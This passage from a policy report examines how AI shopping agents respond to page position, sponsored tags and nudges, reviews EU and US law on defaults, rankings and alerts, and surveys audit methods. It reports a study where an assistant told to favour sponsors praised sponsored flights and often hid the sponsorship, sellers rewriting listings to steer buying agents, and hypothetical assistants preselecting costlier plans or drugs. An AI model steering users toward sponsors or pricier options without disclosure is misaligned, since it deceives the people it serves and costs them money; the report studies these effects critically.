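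The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories. They randomised the products' positions and tags, and varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They then fitted a statistical model in which each product has a score made up of contributions from its position, price and other features. The chance that the agent picks product j is

e^(score of j) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all eight products.

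If the eight products were identical, an agent that ignored position would pick each of them 12.5 percent of the time. The fitted scores give these chances instead:

| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first | 11 percent | 37 percent | 13 percent |
| Top row, second | 27 percent | 12 percent | 8 percent |
| Top row, third | 23 percent | 12 percent | 20 percent |
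| Top row, fourth | 15 percent | 12 percent | 17 percent |
| Bottom row, first | 3 percent | 13 percent | 9 percent |
| Bottom row, second | 8 percent | 4 percent | 6 percent |
| Bottom row, third | 7 percent | 4 percent | 14 percent |
| Bottom row, fourth | 5 percent | 4 percent | 12 percent |

All three models favoured the top row, but no single position was best for all of them. The advantage of the top left corner was three times as large with GPT-4.1 as with Claude Sonnet 4. With both of these models, a seller who moved a product from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without reducing its chance of being picked. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise the price by only 17 percent.

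Position may matter so much because no product was clearly best, and a person might also choose the first acceptable item when products are nearly tied. But the agents also sometimes failed to choose a product that was clearly better. When the listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a lower-rated listing 29 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15 percent. The agents made far fewer mistakes when the ratings differed more.

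These preferences can change suddenly when a model is updated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. Shoppers who used it would have started getting different products even if neither the shop nor their instructions had changed.

Telling the agents to ignore position had little effect. They still favoured certain positions when they received the products as a plain text list without a picture of the page, so the effect isn't a fault in how the models read images. With the text list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. A shop could shuffle the list for each agent. This would spread the advantage evenly across sellers, although each choice would be just as arbitrary.

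### Why a sponsored label counts against a product

ACES seems to contradict the flight study on sponsorship. A "Sponsored" tag made all three agents slightly less likely to pick a product. If they would otherwise have picked it 10 percent of the time, the tag lowered that rate to between 7.9 and 8.9 percent. An "Overall Pick" tag, which presents the product as the shop's own recommendation, raised the same 10 percent rate to 20 percent with GPT-4.1, 24 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

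Claude Sonnet 4 was in both studies, so the contrast isn't only between different models. In ACES, the models discounted the sponsored tag. In the flight study, when Claude Sonnet 4 answered without reasoning first and mentioned the sponsored flight, it described that flight more favourably than the requested one in 82 to 93 percent of cases. The likely explanation is that the company running the flight assistant had told it to favour the sponsors, while the models in ACES were told to shop for the user and saw the sponsored tag as information on someone else's page.

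The penalty for the sponsored tag is also small compared with the benefit of the position a sponsor pays for. If all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the one in the bottom right corner about 5 percent of the time. Moving that product to the second place in the top row and adding the sponsored tag would raise this to about 24 percent. An agent that penalizes sponsored tags can still end up buying sponsored products, because it doesn't correct for the position the advertiser paid for.

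Sellers can also influence the agents through a listing's text. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent without inventing features. That product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Only a quarter of the rewrites had a clear effect, including one that raised a phone cover's share by almost 24 points.

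### Are agents easier to steer than people?

Unlike ACES, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) included a human comparison. It tested 17 models with ABxLab, software that alters a web page before the agent sees it. Ten were from OpenAI: GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, smaller versions of each, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, o3 and o4-Mini. The others were DeepSeek-R1, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet.

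Each agent had two similar products open in separate tabs and had to put one in the basket. In some trials ABxLab added a line under a product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a claim that experts recommended it. The researchers ran more than 80,000 trials and also had 30 people make 50 such choices each.

Seeing a product first changed people's chance of choosing it by 4 percentage points. A higher rating changed it by 5 points, a lower price by 9.4 and an added line by 9.9. The effects on AI agents were often three to ten times as large, and some exceeded 90 points.

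A large effect isn't always a bias. If two products have the same rating and one is cheaper, an agent that always buys the cheaper one shows a price effect of 100 points, and most users would be happy with that choice. A lower price shifted people's choices by only 9.4 points, perhaps because they were careless or cared about something else, such as how the product looks. Responding strongly to the order of the tabs, or to an unsupported claim that something is a best seller, is harder to defend. The human figures come from only 30 people, who were not spending their own money.

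*AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison, in which leading language models did a decision task designed for people. In the task, gathering information has a cost and choices have measurable payoffs. The models responded far more strongly than people to defaults, suggestions, highlighted information and nudges calculated to help a person with limited time to think. Some models paid too much for information or ignored information they already had.

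Judged by the task's payoffs, the nudges moved the models towards worse choices in some cases and better ones in others. A default could therefore help or harm an agent more than it would a person, depending on how well it is chosen. Asking the models to reason step by step or showing them examples of human choices didn't reliably reduce their sensitivity to nudges. Recent reasoning models came closer to human levels of sensitivity in some configurations, but used considerable computing power.

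The most recent study, *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026), found that rank affected AI agents less than it affects people. Five language models shopped in 7,000 sessions at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before acting. The agents inspected more products than people do in real shopping data. Like people, they were less likely to inspect products lower in the list, but the drop was smaller.

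The agents were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list. Language models often use material in the middle of a long text less well than material at either end, and the same weakness seems to affect lists. More reasoning effort reduced the disadvantage of middle positions in every model that showed it. After the agents had inspected the products, position affected their final choices mainly at lower levels of reasoning effort.

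| Study | Models | What the agent had in front of it | Main finding on position or nudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allouah and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Eight products on one screen | Large position effects that differ by model and version |
| Cherep and colleagues | 17 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek | Two products in separate tabs | Stronger responses than people to order, price, ratings and added claims |
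| Cherep | Leading language models, some built for reasoning | A decision task with costly information | Far more sensitive than people to defaults and suggestions |
| Wadi and Ma | Five language models at several reasoning levels | A ranked list of products to inspect | Less affected by rank than people when inspecting, with a penalty for the middle |

Separating looking from choosing, as the hotel model does, resolves most of the disagreement. People don't see much of a list because they stop reading, whereas agents can easily read on, so rank has less effect on what agents examine. In the ABxLab trials, the agent had only two products and could hardly overlook either, so the large effects arose when it chose between them.

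In an invented example, a person examines the third product in a list 20 percent of the time and an agent 80 percent, and each buys it 30 percent of the times they examine it. The person therefore buys it 6 percent of the time and the agent 24 percent. If the shop adds a badge that raises the 30 percent to 35 for the person and 50 for the agent, the person buys the product 7 percent of the time and the agent 40 percent. A shop that wants to steer agents would then do better to change its badges and descriptions than its ranking, which is close to what Wadi and Ma conclude.

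ACES fits this account less well, because its agents could see all eight products and position still strongly affected their choices. Reasoning effort may explain part of the difference. Wadi and Ma found that position affected final choices mainly when models reasoned little, and GPT-4.1, for instance, has no separate reasoning stage. The ACES models are also from 2025, and newer agents may well be less sensitive to position, but the change in Gemini's preferred row is a reason to test each release.

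More reasoning helps an agent that has overlooked the middle of a list, but it may lead a model to favor the sponsor when it has to weigh a user's interests against a sponsor's. In the flight study, reasoning increased sponsored recommendations to wealthier users by 17.5 percentage points on average (95 percent confidence interval 7.1 to 27.9). It reduced them by 9 points for poorer users, though that difference could be due to chance. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight to wealthier users less often with extended reasoning. It never did so with extended reasoning, and its average for that group implies a rate of nearly 60 percent without it.

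Whoever runs the agent pays for that reasoning. A company that offers free shopping help therefore has a reason to choose a fast, cheap setting, where a product's position in the list affects recommendations most. Users cannot easily tell which setting produced a recommendation.

An agent also passes on the shop's ranking in a form the user can't recognise. Suppose GPT-4.1 reads a page of eight similar kettles and recommends one, citing its good reviews. The user sees this recommendation, but not that the kettle was in the top left corner of the page or that its maker had paid for that position. The shop may have labelled the advert correctly, as rules on paid rankings can require, but the user doesn't see the label that the agent read.

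## What European and American law says about defaults, rankings and alerts

Since 2022, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law on how businesses treat consumers, has required shops that show consumers search results to make clear which sellers paid for a higher place. Neither the EU nor the United States has a law on choice architecture as a whole. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls the EU's newer digital laws "narrow by design", and American rules are split between agencies. Whether a preselected option is legal therefore depends on who runs the system, who uses it and what harm results.

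### Deceptive screens and ranked lists

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, which store other people's material and show it to the public. Article 25 forbids platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise distort their ability to make free and informed decisions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may issue guidelines on particular practices. The first practice listed in the article, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, is giving some choices more prominence than others.

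That wording fits presets and rankings well, but Article 25 excludes any practice covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or by EU data-protection law. The directive covers most of the ways marketplaces influence purchases, so Article 25 matters least for purchases.

Article 27, on rankings, requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main factors that determine what their software recommends, and why some count for more than others. Platforms that offer several ways of ranking must let users switch between them easily. Small companies are exempt from both articles. A hotel marketplace could comply by listing price, location and past bookings as factors, without explaining why a particular hotel came first or disclosing that past bookings partly reflect the hotel's earlier position in the ranking.

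These rules have not ended the practices they target. In May 2025 the campaign group Bits of Freedom examined Facebook, Snapchat, TikTok, Shein, Zalando and Booking.com. Its *New research shows online platforms use manipulative design to influence users* (2025) reports that these platforms still steered people towards choices that benefited the companies, in possible breach of Articles 25 and 27. These findings are not legal rulings. The Commission has also examined platform design under a different part of the Act. The University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) explains that a platform's design is treated as a possible source of "systemic risks" under Article 34, which applies only to the largest platforms and search engines.

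### Gatekeepers and their own products

The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to a few very large companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, including Alphabet, Amazon and Apple. Article 6(5) forbids them to rank their own products and services above similar ones from other companies, and requires them to rank fairly and transparently. The Commission can establish a breach without showing that any consumer made a worse choice, but it must show that the gatekeeper treated its own product more favourably, which is difficult if the product might have ranked first on merit.

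The same Act also requires gatekeepers to let people easily change default settings that steer them to the gatekeeper's own services. For certain products, such as search engines and browsers, gatekeepers must ask people to choose from a list of providers at first use. This replaces a default with an active choice, although a provider's position in the list can still affect whether people choose it.

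### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025 and covers any company or public body that supplies or uses an AI system in the EU. To prove a breach of its ban on manipulation, an authority must show four things:

- The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect was to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
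- As a result, people made a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

The words "or effect" matter for a model that learns by trial and error which layout sells most, because it may distort people's behaviour without instructions to do so. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, a company need not have intended the harm. But the Act refers to "purposefully manipulative" techniques, and it is unclear how "purposefully" applies to a technique that no person chose.

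The significant-harm threshold in the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation excludes most everyday steering. According to the recitals, the harm must have a sufficiently important effect on someone's health or finances, and ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself manipulation. The ban would not cover a badge that leads a shopper to buy a slightly worse kettle. It does cover harm to people other than the person manipulated, so it might apply to an alert that leads doctors to prescribe addictive drugs their patients don't need. It probably would not have applied to Practice Fusion's pain alert, however, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

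### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would close the gap in Article 25. It describes the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive as a "general safety net" that predates personalisation and the data economy. The proposal would repeal the directive, re-enact its substance as a regulation that applies directly in all member states, and add new rules on digital practices.

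Article 10 would forbid any business selling to consumers from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate them, or to materially distort their economic behaviour. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the wording resembles that of Article 25, but the ban covers every trader with an online interface. It also comes with a blacklist of designs that would always be unfair, which the Commission could extend without a new law. According to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the full list of banned practices has 62 entries. Ten are dark patterns, including making a highlighted option look like the only one available.

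None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. Goodwin expected in 2025 that this could happen by late 2027, in which case the rules would apply by late 2028. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports that the Commission currently only coordinates national authorities in large cross-border cases. Under the wider package, it could investigate these cases itself and fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover.

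The size of the problem is uncertain. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), by BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, puts the financial harm from unfair digital practices at €7.9 billion or more a year. The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, but Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) notes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that this figure includes the value of lost time, so the two aren't comparable. Industry groups dispute the need for new rules. In a joint letter, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) and others cite an October 2024 opinion from the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which they say found the evidence not robust enough. That opinion concerns an earlier review of consumer law, so it can't settle whether the 2026 estimate is sound.

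The proposal would let users switch off addictive features, such as endless scrolling and automatic video play, but would leave them on by default. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that Katarina Barley, a Social Democrat member of the European Parliament, wants them off by default. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, replies that many adults like some of them, such as the counters that language apps use to reward daily practice. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate for the Greens, fears a new version of the cookie banner.

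The research on defaults supports Barley's view that the default setting matters, but not her conclusion that everything should be off by default. A user who never opens the settings would keep whatever a designer or legislator had selected. Asking everyone to choose at first use would avoid that, but would add the extra screen that van Sparrentak dislikes.

### The Amazon Prime settlement

In American law, a "negative option" is a default that costs money, in which a seller treats a customer's silence, or failure to cancel, as agreement to pay. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 allows such offers online if the seller clearly discloses the terms before taking billing details, gets the customer's express informed consent before charging them, and provides a simple way to stop the charges.

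The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, sued Amazon under this law in June 2023 over its Prime membership. It alleged that Amazon made the option to buy without joining Prime hard to find at checkout, and that some buttons didn't make clear that pressing them started a subscription. To cancel, members had to go through four pages with six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon staff called this process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War.

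In September 2025, shortly before the trial, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. Amazon settled a few days into the trial without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and refund $1.5 billion to an estimated 35 million customers, about $43 each. It also agreed to provide a clear button for declining Prime, which can't be worded like "No, I don't want Free Shipping".

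The case shows that a company can pay heavily for how it designs an interface, but it is a limited precedent for AI systems that choose a layout. The judge's ruling concerned the order in which Amazon presented information, and Amazon settled before the jury could decide whether one button's prominence had undermined customers' consent. As in the Practice Fusion case, the agency also had revealing internal messages, including one that called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer".

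The FTC had meanwhile tried to write more detailed rules. Its "click-to-cancel" rule would have required businesses to make canceling a subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis, so the decision doesn't mean that such a rule is unlawful.

### When decision support is a medical device

The FTC oversees shops, whereas medical software may fall under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. A 2016 law excludes clinical decision support software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as guidelines. It must support a health professional with recommendations. And it must let that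 professional independently review the basis for them, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

In January 2026 the FDA revised *Clinical Decision Support Software*, its guidance on these conditions. The guidance doesn't bind courts, but it describes when the agency plans to enforce the rules. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

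Software is less likely to qualify for the exemption when the decision is urgent, because a clinician who has to act within minutes is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for a recommendation. Urgency here means how soon the medical decision must be made, not how forcefully the screen presents it. Vanderbilt's pop-up and side panel gave the same prediction and offered the same responses, so the FDA's conditions give little reason to classify them differently, even though the pop-up had a much larger effect.

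For the review condition, the FDA recommends that software explain its purpose, the patient information it used, the logic of its method and the evidence behind it. This helps clinicians who want to check a recommendation, but the condition requires only that they be able to review the basis for it, whether or not they do. In the simulation by Biro's team, physicians could read every drafted reply in full but still missed most of the planted errors.

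### Transparency about predictive tools

Most American hospitals use certified patient-record software, partly because federal payment programmes reward them for it. Another federal rule, issued in 2024, set certification requirements for companies that supply predictive tools with this software. From January 2025, it required them to give users 31 pieces of information about each tool, including its intended use, its training data, tests of its accuracy and fairness, and who funded its development.

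The funding entry is the most relevant to sponsored alerts, because a hospital could have used it to learn that a drug company had paid for one. But the information doesn't have to appear beside the alert, so a doctor might not see it during a visit. The entry also describes the tool in general and doesn't explain why the tool recommended a particular drug for a particular patient.

In December 2025 the federal health department proposed dropping these "model card" requirements as part of a large reduction in certification rules. It argued that they burden developers and bring users little benefit. Few clinicians may well read the cards, but hospital committees that buy software and researchers who investigate it could also use them. Without the requirement, these groups would depend on what each vendor agreed to disclose.

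### A shopping assistant that preselects the costlier plan

Suppose a customer asks a retailer's AI assistant for a mobile phone plan. Two plans cover everything the customer needs, one for €10 a month and the other for €18. The assistant puts the €18 plan in the basket, shows the price clearly and includes a visible link to other plans. Everything on the screen is true, but the customer taps "confirm" and pays €96 more a year than necessary.

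The table shows how existing rules would apply to the same offer in Europe and in the United States.

| Rule | When it applies | What an authority must prove | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Any business selling to consumers | The preselection falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort an average consumer's decision | No general ban on defaults |
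| EU Consumer Rights Directive, Article 22 | Extra payments on top of the main price | The seller inferred consent to the extra from a preselected option | A costlier main plan is not an extra |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Platforms that host other sellers | Deception, manipulation or distorted choice | Excludes practices covered by the directive in the first row |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 6(5) | Gatekeepers ranking their own products | Better treatment than similar products from others | Both plans may come from the same company |
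| AI Act, Article 5 | AI systems | Manipulation, distortion, a changed decision and significant harm | €96 a year is probably too little |
| Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act | Plans that renew until cancelled | Unclear terms, no informed consent or no simple way to cancel | The price was clear and the customer confirmed |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Most American businesses | Deception, or substantial injury that customers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | The cheaper plan was one tap away |

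Article 22 of the Consumer Rights Directive comes closest to directly banning a default. If the assistant had ticked a box adding €8 of phone insurance, the customer could demand the money back. But the assistant chose a more expensive plan instead, so the article probably doesn't cover the extra €8. A designer could therefore probably avoid the article by including the insurance in a "plus" plan and preselecting that plan.

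The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive offers the best chance in Europe of challenging the default. An authority could argue that a careful trader wouldn't preselect the costlier of two suitable plans, citing evidence that many customers take the €10 plan when nothing is preselected. Its case would be much easier if the assistant had falsely called the €18 plan "the cheapest that meets your needs". A default alone is hard to challenge under rules on deception because it contains no claim.

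Adding up losses across customers may not be enough to meet the AI Act's threshold of significant harm, even though Article 5 also covers harm to groups. A million customers who each overpay by €96 a year lose €96 million together, but if such totals were enough, nearly any successful sales technique at a large company could count as significant harm. The recital on ordinary commerce suggests that legislators didn't want that.

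Under Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act, the authority would no longer have to show a lack of professional diligence. It would only have to show that the design was likely to manipulate consumers or distort their decisions. The blacklist entry on highlighted options might not apply to the screen, because the link is visible.

The proposal also has rules for AI agents that make purchases. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), Article 26 would cover both retailers' own assistants and independent ones. When first using an assistant, customers would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only certain kinds, or none. But if the assistant's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, it would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the customer had chosen.

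This would help with the sponsored flights in the study by Wu and colleagues, where models often didn't mention the sponsorship. It may help less with the phone plan. The retailer is both the assistant's provider and the merchant, so it is doubtful whether wanting to sell a more expensive plan counts as a conflict of interest "with the merchant". Even if it does, the customer in the example already confirmed the purchase, and at Penda a compulsory click on each red pop-up achieved little in the first month. A confirmation screen comparing the €18 plan with the €10 one would probably do more than one with a disclosure and a button.

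Customers could also send their own AI agent to the shop. In August 2026 an American appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Comet, the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent. According to Legal 500, the court held on the evidence before it that, under a federal computer-crime law, the user directing the agent was accessing Amazon's systems, not Perplexity. An independent agent has no stake in selling the €18 plan unless someone pays it, but the shop's layout may still influence its choices.

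### A record system that queues a branded drug

Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "We should start you on something for your blood pressure." The record system's model queues an order for a new branded drug that costs $200 a month. Several older generic drugs would suit the patient equally well for $10 a month. No generic copy of the branded drug exists, so a pharmacist can't substitute one. The doctor signs the order, which adds $2,280 a year to the cost of treatment.

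If the manufacturer paid the software company to favour its drug, and a federal health programme may cover the drug, prosecutors could use the Anti-Kickback Statute, as they did against Practice Fusion. They would have to prove that the payment was for promoting the drug. If nobody paid, the statute doesn't apply. The model may instead have learned to queue the drug because specialists at the hospital often prescribe it, or because doctors rarely change that order.

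The FDA's rules might apply even without a payment. The queued order amounts to a single recommendation, and the 2026 exception covers those only when just one option is appropriate. Here several drugs are appropriate, so the agency could treat the function as a medical device. The company could try to avoid this by listing all the suitable drugs with the branded one already ticked, which would look more like the range of options the FDA prefers. But the tick would still act as a default, as it did in the trial by Bongiovanni and colleagues.

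Device regulation might not solve the problem either. The FDA would ask whether the software is safe and effective for its intended use. If the branded drug works as well as the generics, a model that always chooses it could pass. The agency does not review whether software is commercially neutral or whether it wastes a patient's money.

Under the 2024 transparency rule, the hospital could have learned that a manufacturer had funded the tool, if the health-record company supplied it as part of certified software. If the tool had no sponsor, the funding entry would name only the health-record company, and the hospital would have to find the bias in the model's recommendations.

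In Europe, most of the consumer rules would not apply because the doctor is acting professionally. The proposed Digital Fairness Act also covers only dealings between businesses and consumers, and the rules for online platforms and gatekeepers' marketplaces would not cover an ordinary hospital record system. The AI Act's ban does protect professionals, and harm to the patient would count. But an authority would have to show both a manipulative technique and significant harm, and harm would be hard to show if the drug were equally effective. If the model instead prefilled orders for an addictive drug that patients didn't need, harm would be easier to show, and the case would depend on whether a prefilled order is manipulative.

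Almost no rule therefore applies when a model favors an expensive but suitable drug without a sponsor paying for it to do so. The patient never sees the screen, and the doctor usually doesn't pay for the drug. An insurer may refuse to cover the drug or require approval first, which limits the insurer's costs but doesn't correct the model.

### General duties and specific bans

Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act sets a general duty not to manipulate consumers, and the Act's blacklist bans specific practices. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the Commission's power to extend the blacklist and think that power should cover the whole list, including practices that aren't digital. Otherwise, legislators might have to amend the law to ban each new unfair offline practice.

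A general duty is useful when nobody can list the harmful designs in advance. Suppose a law bans preselected boxes, and a model used to sell the €18 plan can vary anything on the screen. The model could leave both boxes blank, put the costlier plan first and show the cheaper one only after a delay. Someone checking the screen against a list of banned designs might find nothing wrong, but a duty not to distort choices would cover any combination that did so. Such a duty also allows for context, since the same ticked box may help one customer and cost another money.

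This flexibility creates uncertainty. Companies can't easily tell when persuasion becomes manipulation, and an authority may need years and a great deal of evidence to prove manipulation. CERRE's *Harmful Online Choice Architecture* (2024) stresses that many design choices are helpful, so influence alone can't be the test. The more an authority has to prove, the more it depends on experiments or internal documents that the company controls.

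A specific ban is much simpler to enforce. An official can see whether a checkout page contains a pre-ticked insurance box without estimating how many customers the box influenced. Honest companies know what to avoid, and customers can claim a refund without proving that they were inattentive. Anyone can likewise open the page to check whether Amazon has kept its agreement to provide a clear button for declining Prime.

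But bans on defaults can remove useful ones. A general ban on prefilled prescription quantities would have prevented hospitals from replacing a default of 30 tablets with one of 10. Banning interruptive alerts would remove the pop-up that increased documented suicide assessments at Vanderbilt. Lists of banned designs also encourage designers to look for almost identical ones that aren't listed, which is presumably why the proposal includes a separate ban on circumventing its digital rules. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog also expects arguments over whether the Commission may add new absolute bans on its own, since EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature.

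For most commercial screens, the proposal's combination of specific bans and a general duty seems better than either alone. Bans suit designs that rarely help anyone, such as false claims that a product is almost sold out, and the general duty can cover the rest. For medical software, the more pressing problem is that neither kind of rule applies when a default selects an expensive drug but no one paid for that placement. A narrow rule could partly fill this gap by requiring the software to leave the choice blank or preselect the cheapest drug when several are equally suitable. An inspector could test compliance with invented patients, without having to prove intent.

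## How to audit the influence of a screen

An authority enforcing a general duty not to distort choices has to show that a design distorted them. A hospital or a shop may want to know whether its own software distorts choices. Both need to find out how a person's choice would have differed under another layout with the same options and facts.

Take the customer whose shopping assistant preselected the €18 phone plan. Let Y(A) be 1 if the customer buys that plan when it is preselected and 0 if not, and let Y(B) be the same for a screen with nothing preselected. The influence of the preselection on this customer is Y(A) − Y(B). Nobody can observe both values, because the customer decides only once. But an auditor can show the two layouts to two randomly chosen groups. If 55 of 100 customers buy the plan with the preselection and 30 of 100 buy it without, the preselection changed about 25 in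 100 customers' decisions, though the auditor can't tell which customers these were.

Auditing a screen's influence requires comparing it with a second layout, since influence is always relative to some alternative. Both screens must show the same options and facts. If the second screen also leaves out a price, the difference in sales mixes the effect of layout with the effect of missing information.

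### Why a screenshot is not enough

A screenshot can prove that a box was already ticked, but it can't show what the customer would have done with the box unticked.

On a personalised site, a screenshot may not show what the next customer sees. For *You See It, They Don't* (2026), a study of Instagram comments, researchers opened four accounts with the same date of birth and no profile text. Two were set as female and two as male. One of each followed Democratic politicians, the other followed Republican ones, and the researchers did nothing else with the accounts. Instagram still showed the Republican accounts mostly Republican posts and the Democratic accounts mostly Democratic ones.

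Auditors can go further in five ways, listed here roughly by how much access they need.

| Method | Access needed | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | An ordinary user's | What the system displays to different users | What people then choose |
| Changing the page in the browser | Volunteers who install software | How one feature changes the volunteers' choices | Effects in phone apps or on people who don't volunteer |
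| Analysing logs | The operator's records | Past choices under each layout | The effect of a layout, unless layouts varied for known reasons |
| Randomising in live use | The operator's cooperation | The average effect on real users | The effect of layouts nobody tested |
| Inspecting objectives, prompts and contracts | Internal documents | What the designers were trying to do | Whether it worked |

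### Test accounts

A personalised system responds both to who users seem to be and to what they do. If a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old see different posts, the cause may be their ages or the posts they clicked on earlier. To separate the two, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, kept behaviour the same and changed only what the platform could see. They define the effect of changing a visible signal from s₀ to s₁ as

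average of Y with signal s₁ and behaviour π − average of Y with signal s₀ and behaviour π.

Y could be the share of toxic posts in a feed, and π is a fixed rule for reacting to posts. A language model supplied the rule by playing one of 14 invented people. The team ran 80 accounts for each person on the social network X, 1,120 in all, for 24 days starting with the US election of November 2024. Some accounts had the person's own details, while others had a different age, gender or location.

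X's algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning material than its chronological feed. Changing an account's age, gender or location made almost no difference on average. Within groups of accounts playing the same person, statistically significant effects were about twice as common as expected by chance, so perhaps half were due to chance. But the platform seemed to treat the same signal differently depending on the user's behaviour, which would not show up in an overall average.

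Morosini and colleagues argue that any oddities in the model's behaviour cancel out because the accounts they compare share those oddities. This is only partly convincing, because odd clicking creates an unusual account history, which might change how X responds to age. The study also measured only what X displayed and involved no human choices.

A simpler audit is possible for online shops. *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (2023) used anonymous searches on Amazon and found no evidence that unpaid results favoured Amazon's own brands over comparable brands exclusive to other sellers. Anonymous searches remove the influence of past purchases, but this also means they can't reveal favouritism in personalised results.

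Auditors should save everything their test accounts receive, because the platform's record of it may later change. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared what test accounts saw on TikTok and Instagram with what the platforms' official research interfaces returned. The researchers queried those interfaces later, when some of the posts could already have been deleted, removed by moderation or made private.

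### Changing the page in the browser

To measure choices, an auditor needs people, such as volunteers who install a browser extension that alters a page before they see it. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an extension for X that intercepts incoming posts, sends them to the researchers' server for scoring and reordering, and passes the new list to the page. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide, explains that an extension can also edit posts or add its own elements to the page. ABxLab applies the same idea to shopping by AI agents instead of people.

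In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) used a browser extension to study Amazon's own brands, such as Amazon Basics. They asked 1,579 American shoppers to pick household products on Amazon, and one in three had a chosen product delivered, which gave everyone a reason to choose carefully. The extension hid Amazon's brands from one group and the same number of randomly chosen products from another, so that the team could separate the effect of losing those brands from the effect of a shorter list. A third group saw the normal site.

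Hiding products also moved others up. If the extension hid two products near the top, the one Amazon had ranked fifth appeared third. The team recorded both positions, so it could separate the effect of being third from whatever had led Amazon to rank the product fifth. About half of the link between rank and choice reflected quality that the other data didn't capture. The team estimates that moving a product from tenth to first place multiplies by about 2.7 its odds of being chosen over a rival that stays put. Ignoring Amazon's original ranking would have raised that estimate to about 7. The 2.7 figure is imprecise, with a range from about 1.5 to 5, but the correction is clearly large.

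The method worked only in Chrome on a computer, and barely more than half of the 2,879 people who agreed to take part finished the shopping tasks. An extension also can't reveal products that the site left out, because it can only rearrange what the site sends.

### Logs and live experiments

An operator's logs cover far more decisions, but the system usually doesn't assign layouts at random. *Performative Power* (2022) draws on an earlier analysis of search adverts by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who estimated that the first slot added 0.0048 clicks per display compared with the second, a 21 percent increase over the second slot's average. Advertisers weren't assigned to slots at random either, so the figure depends on how well the analysis separated the effect of the slot from the effect of the adverts' quality.

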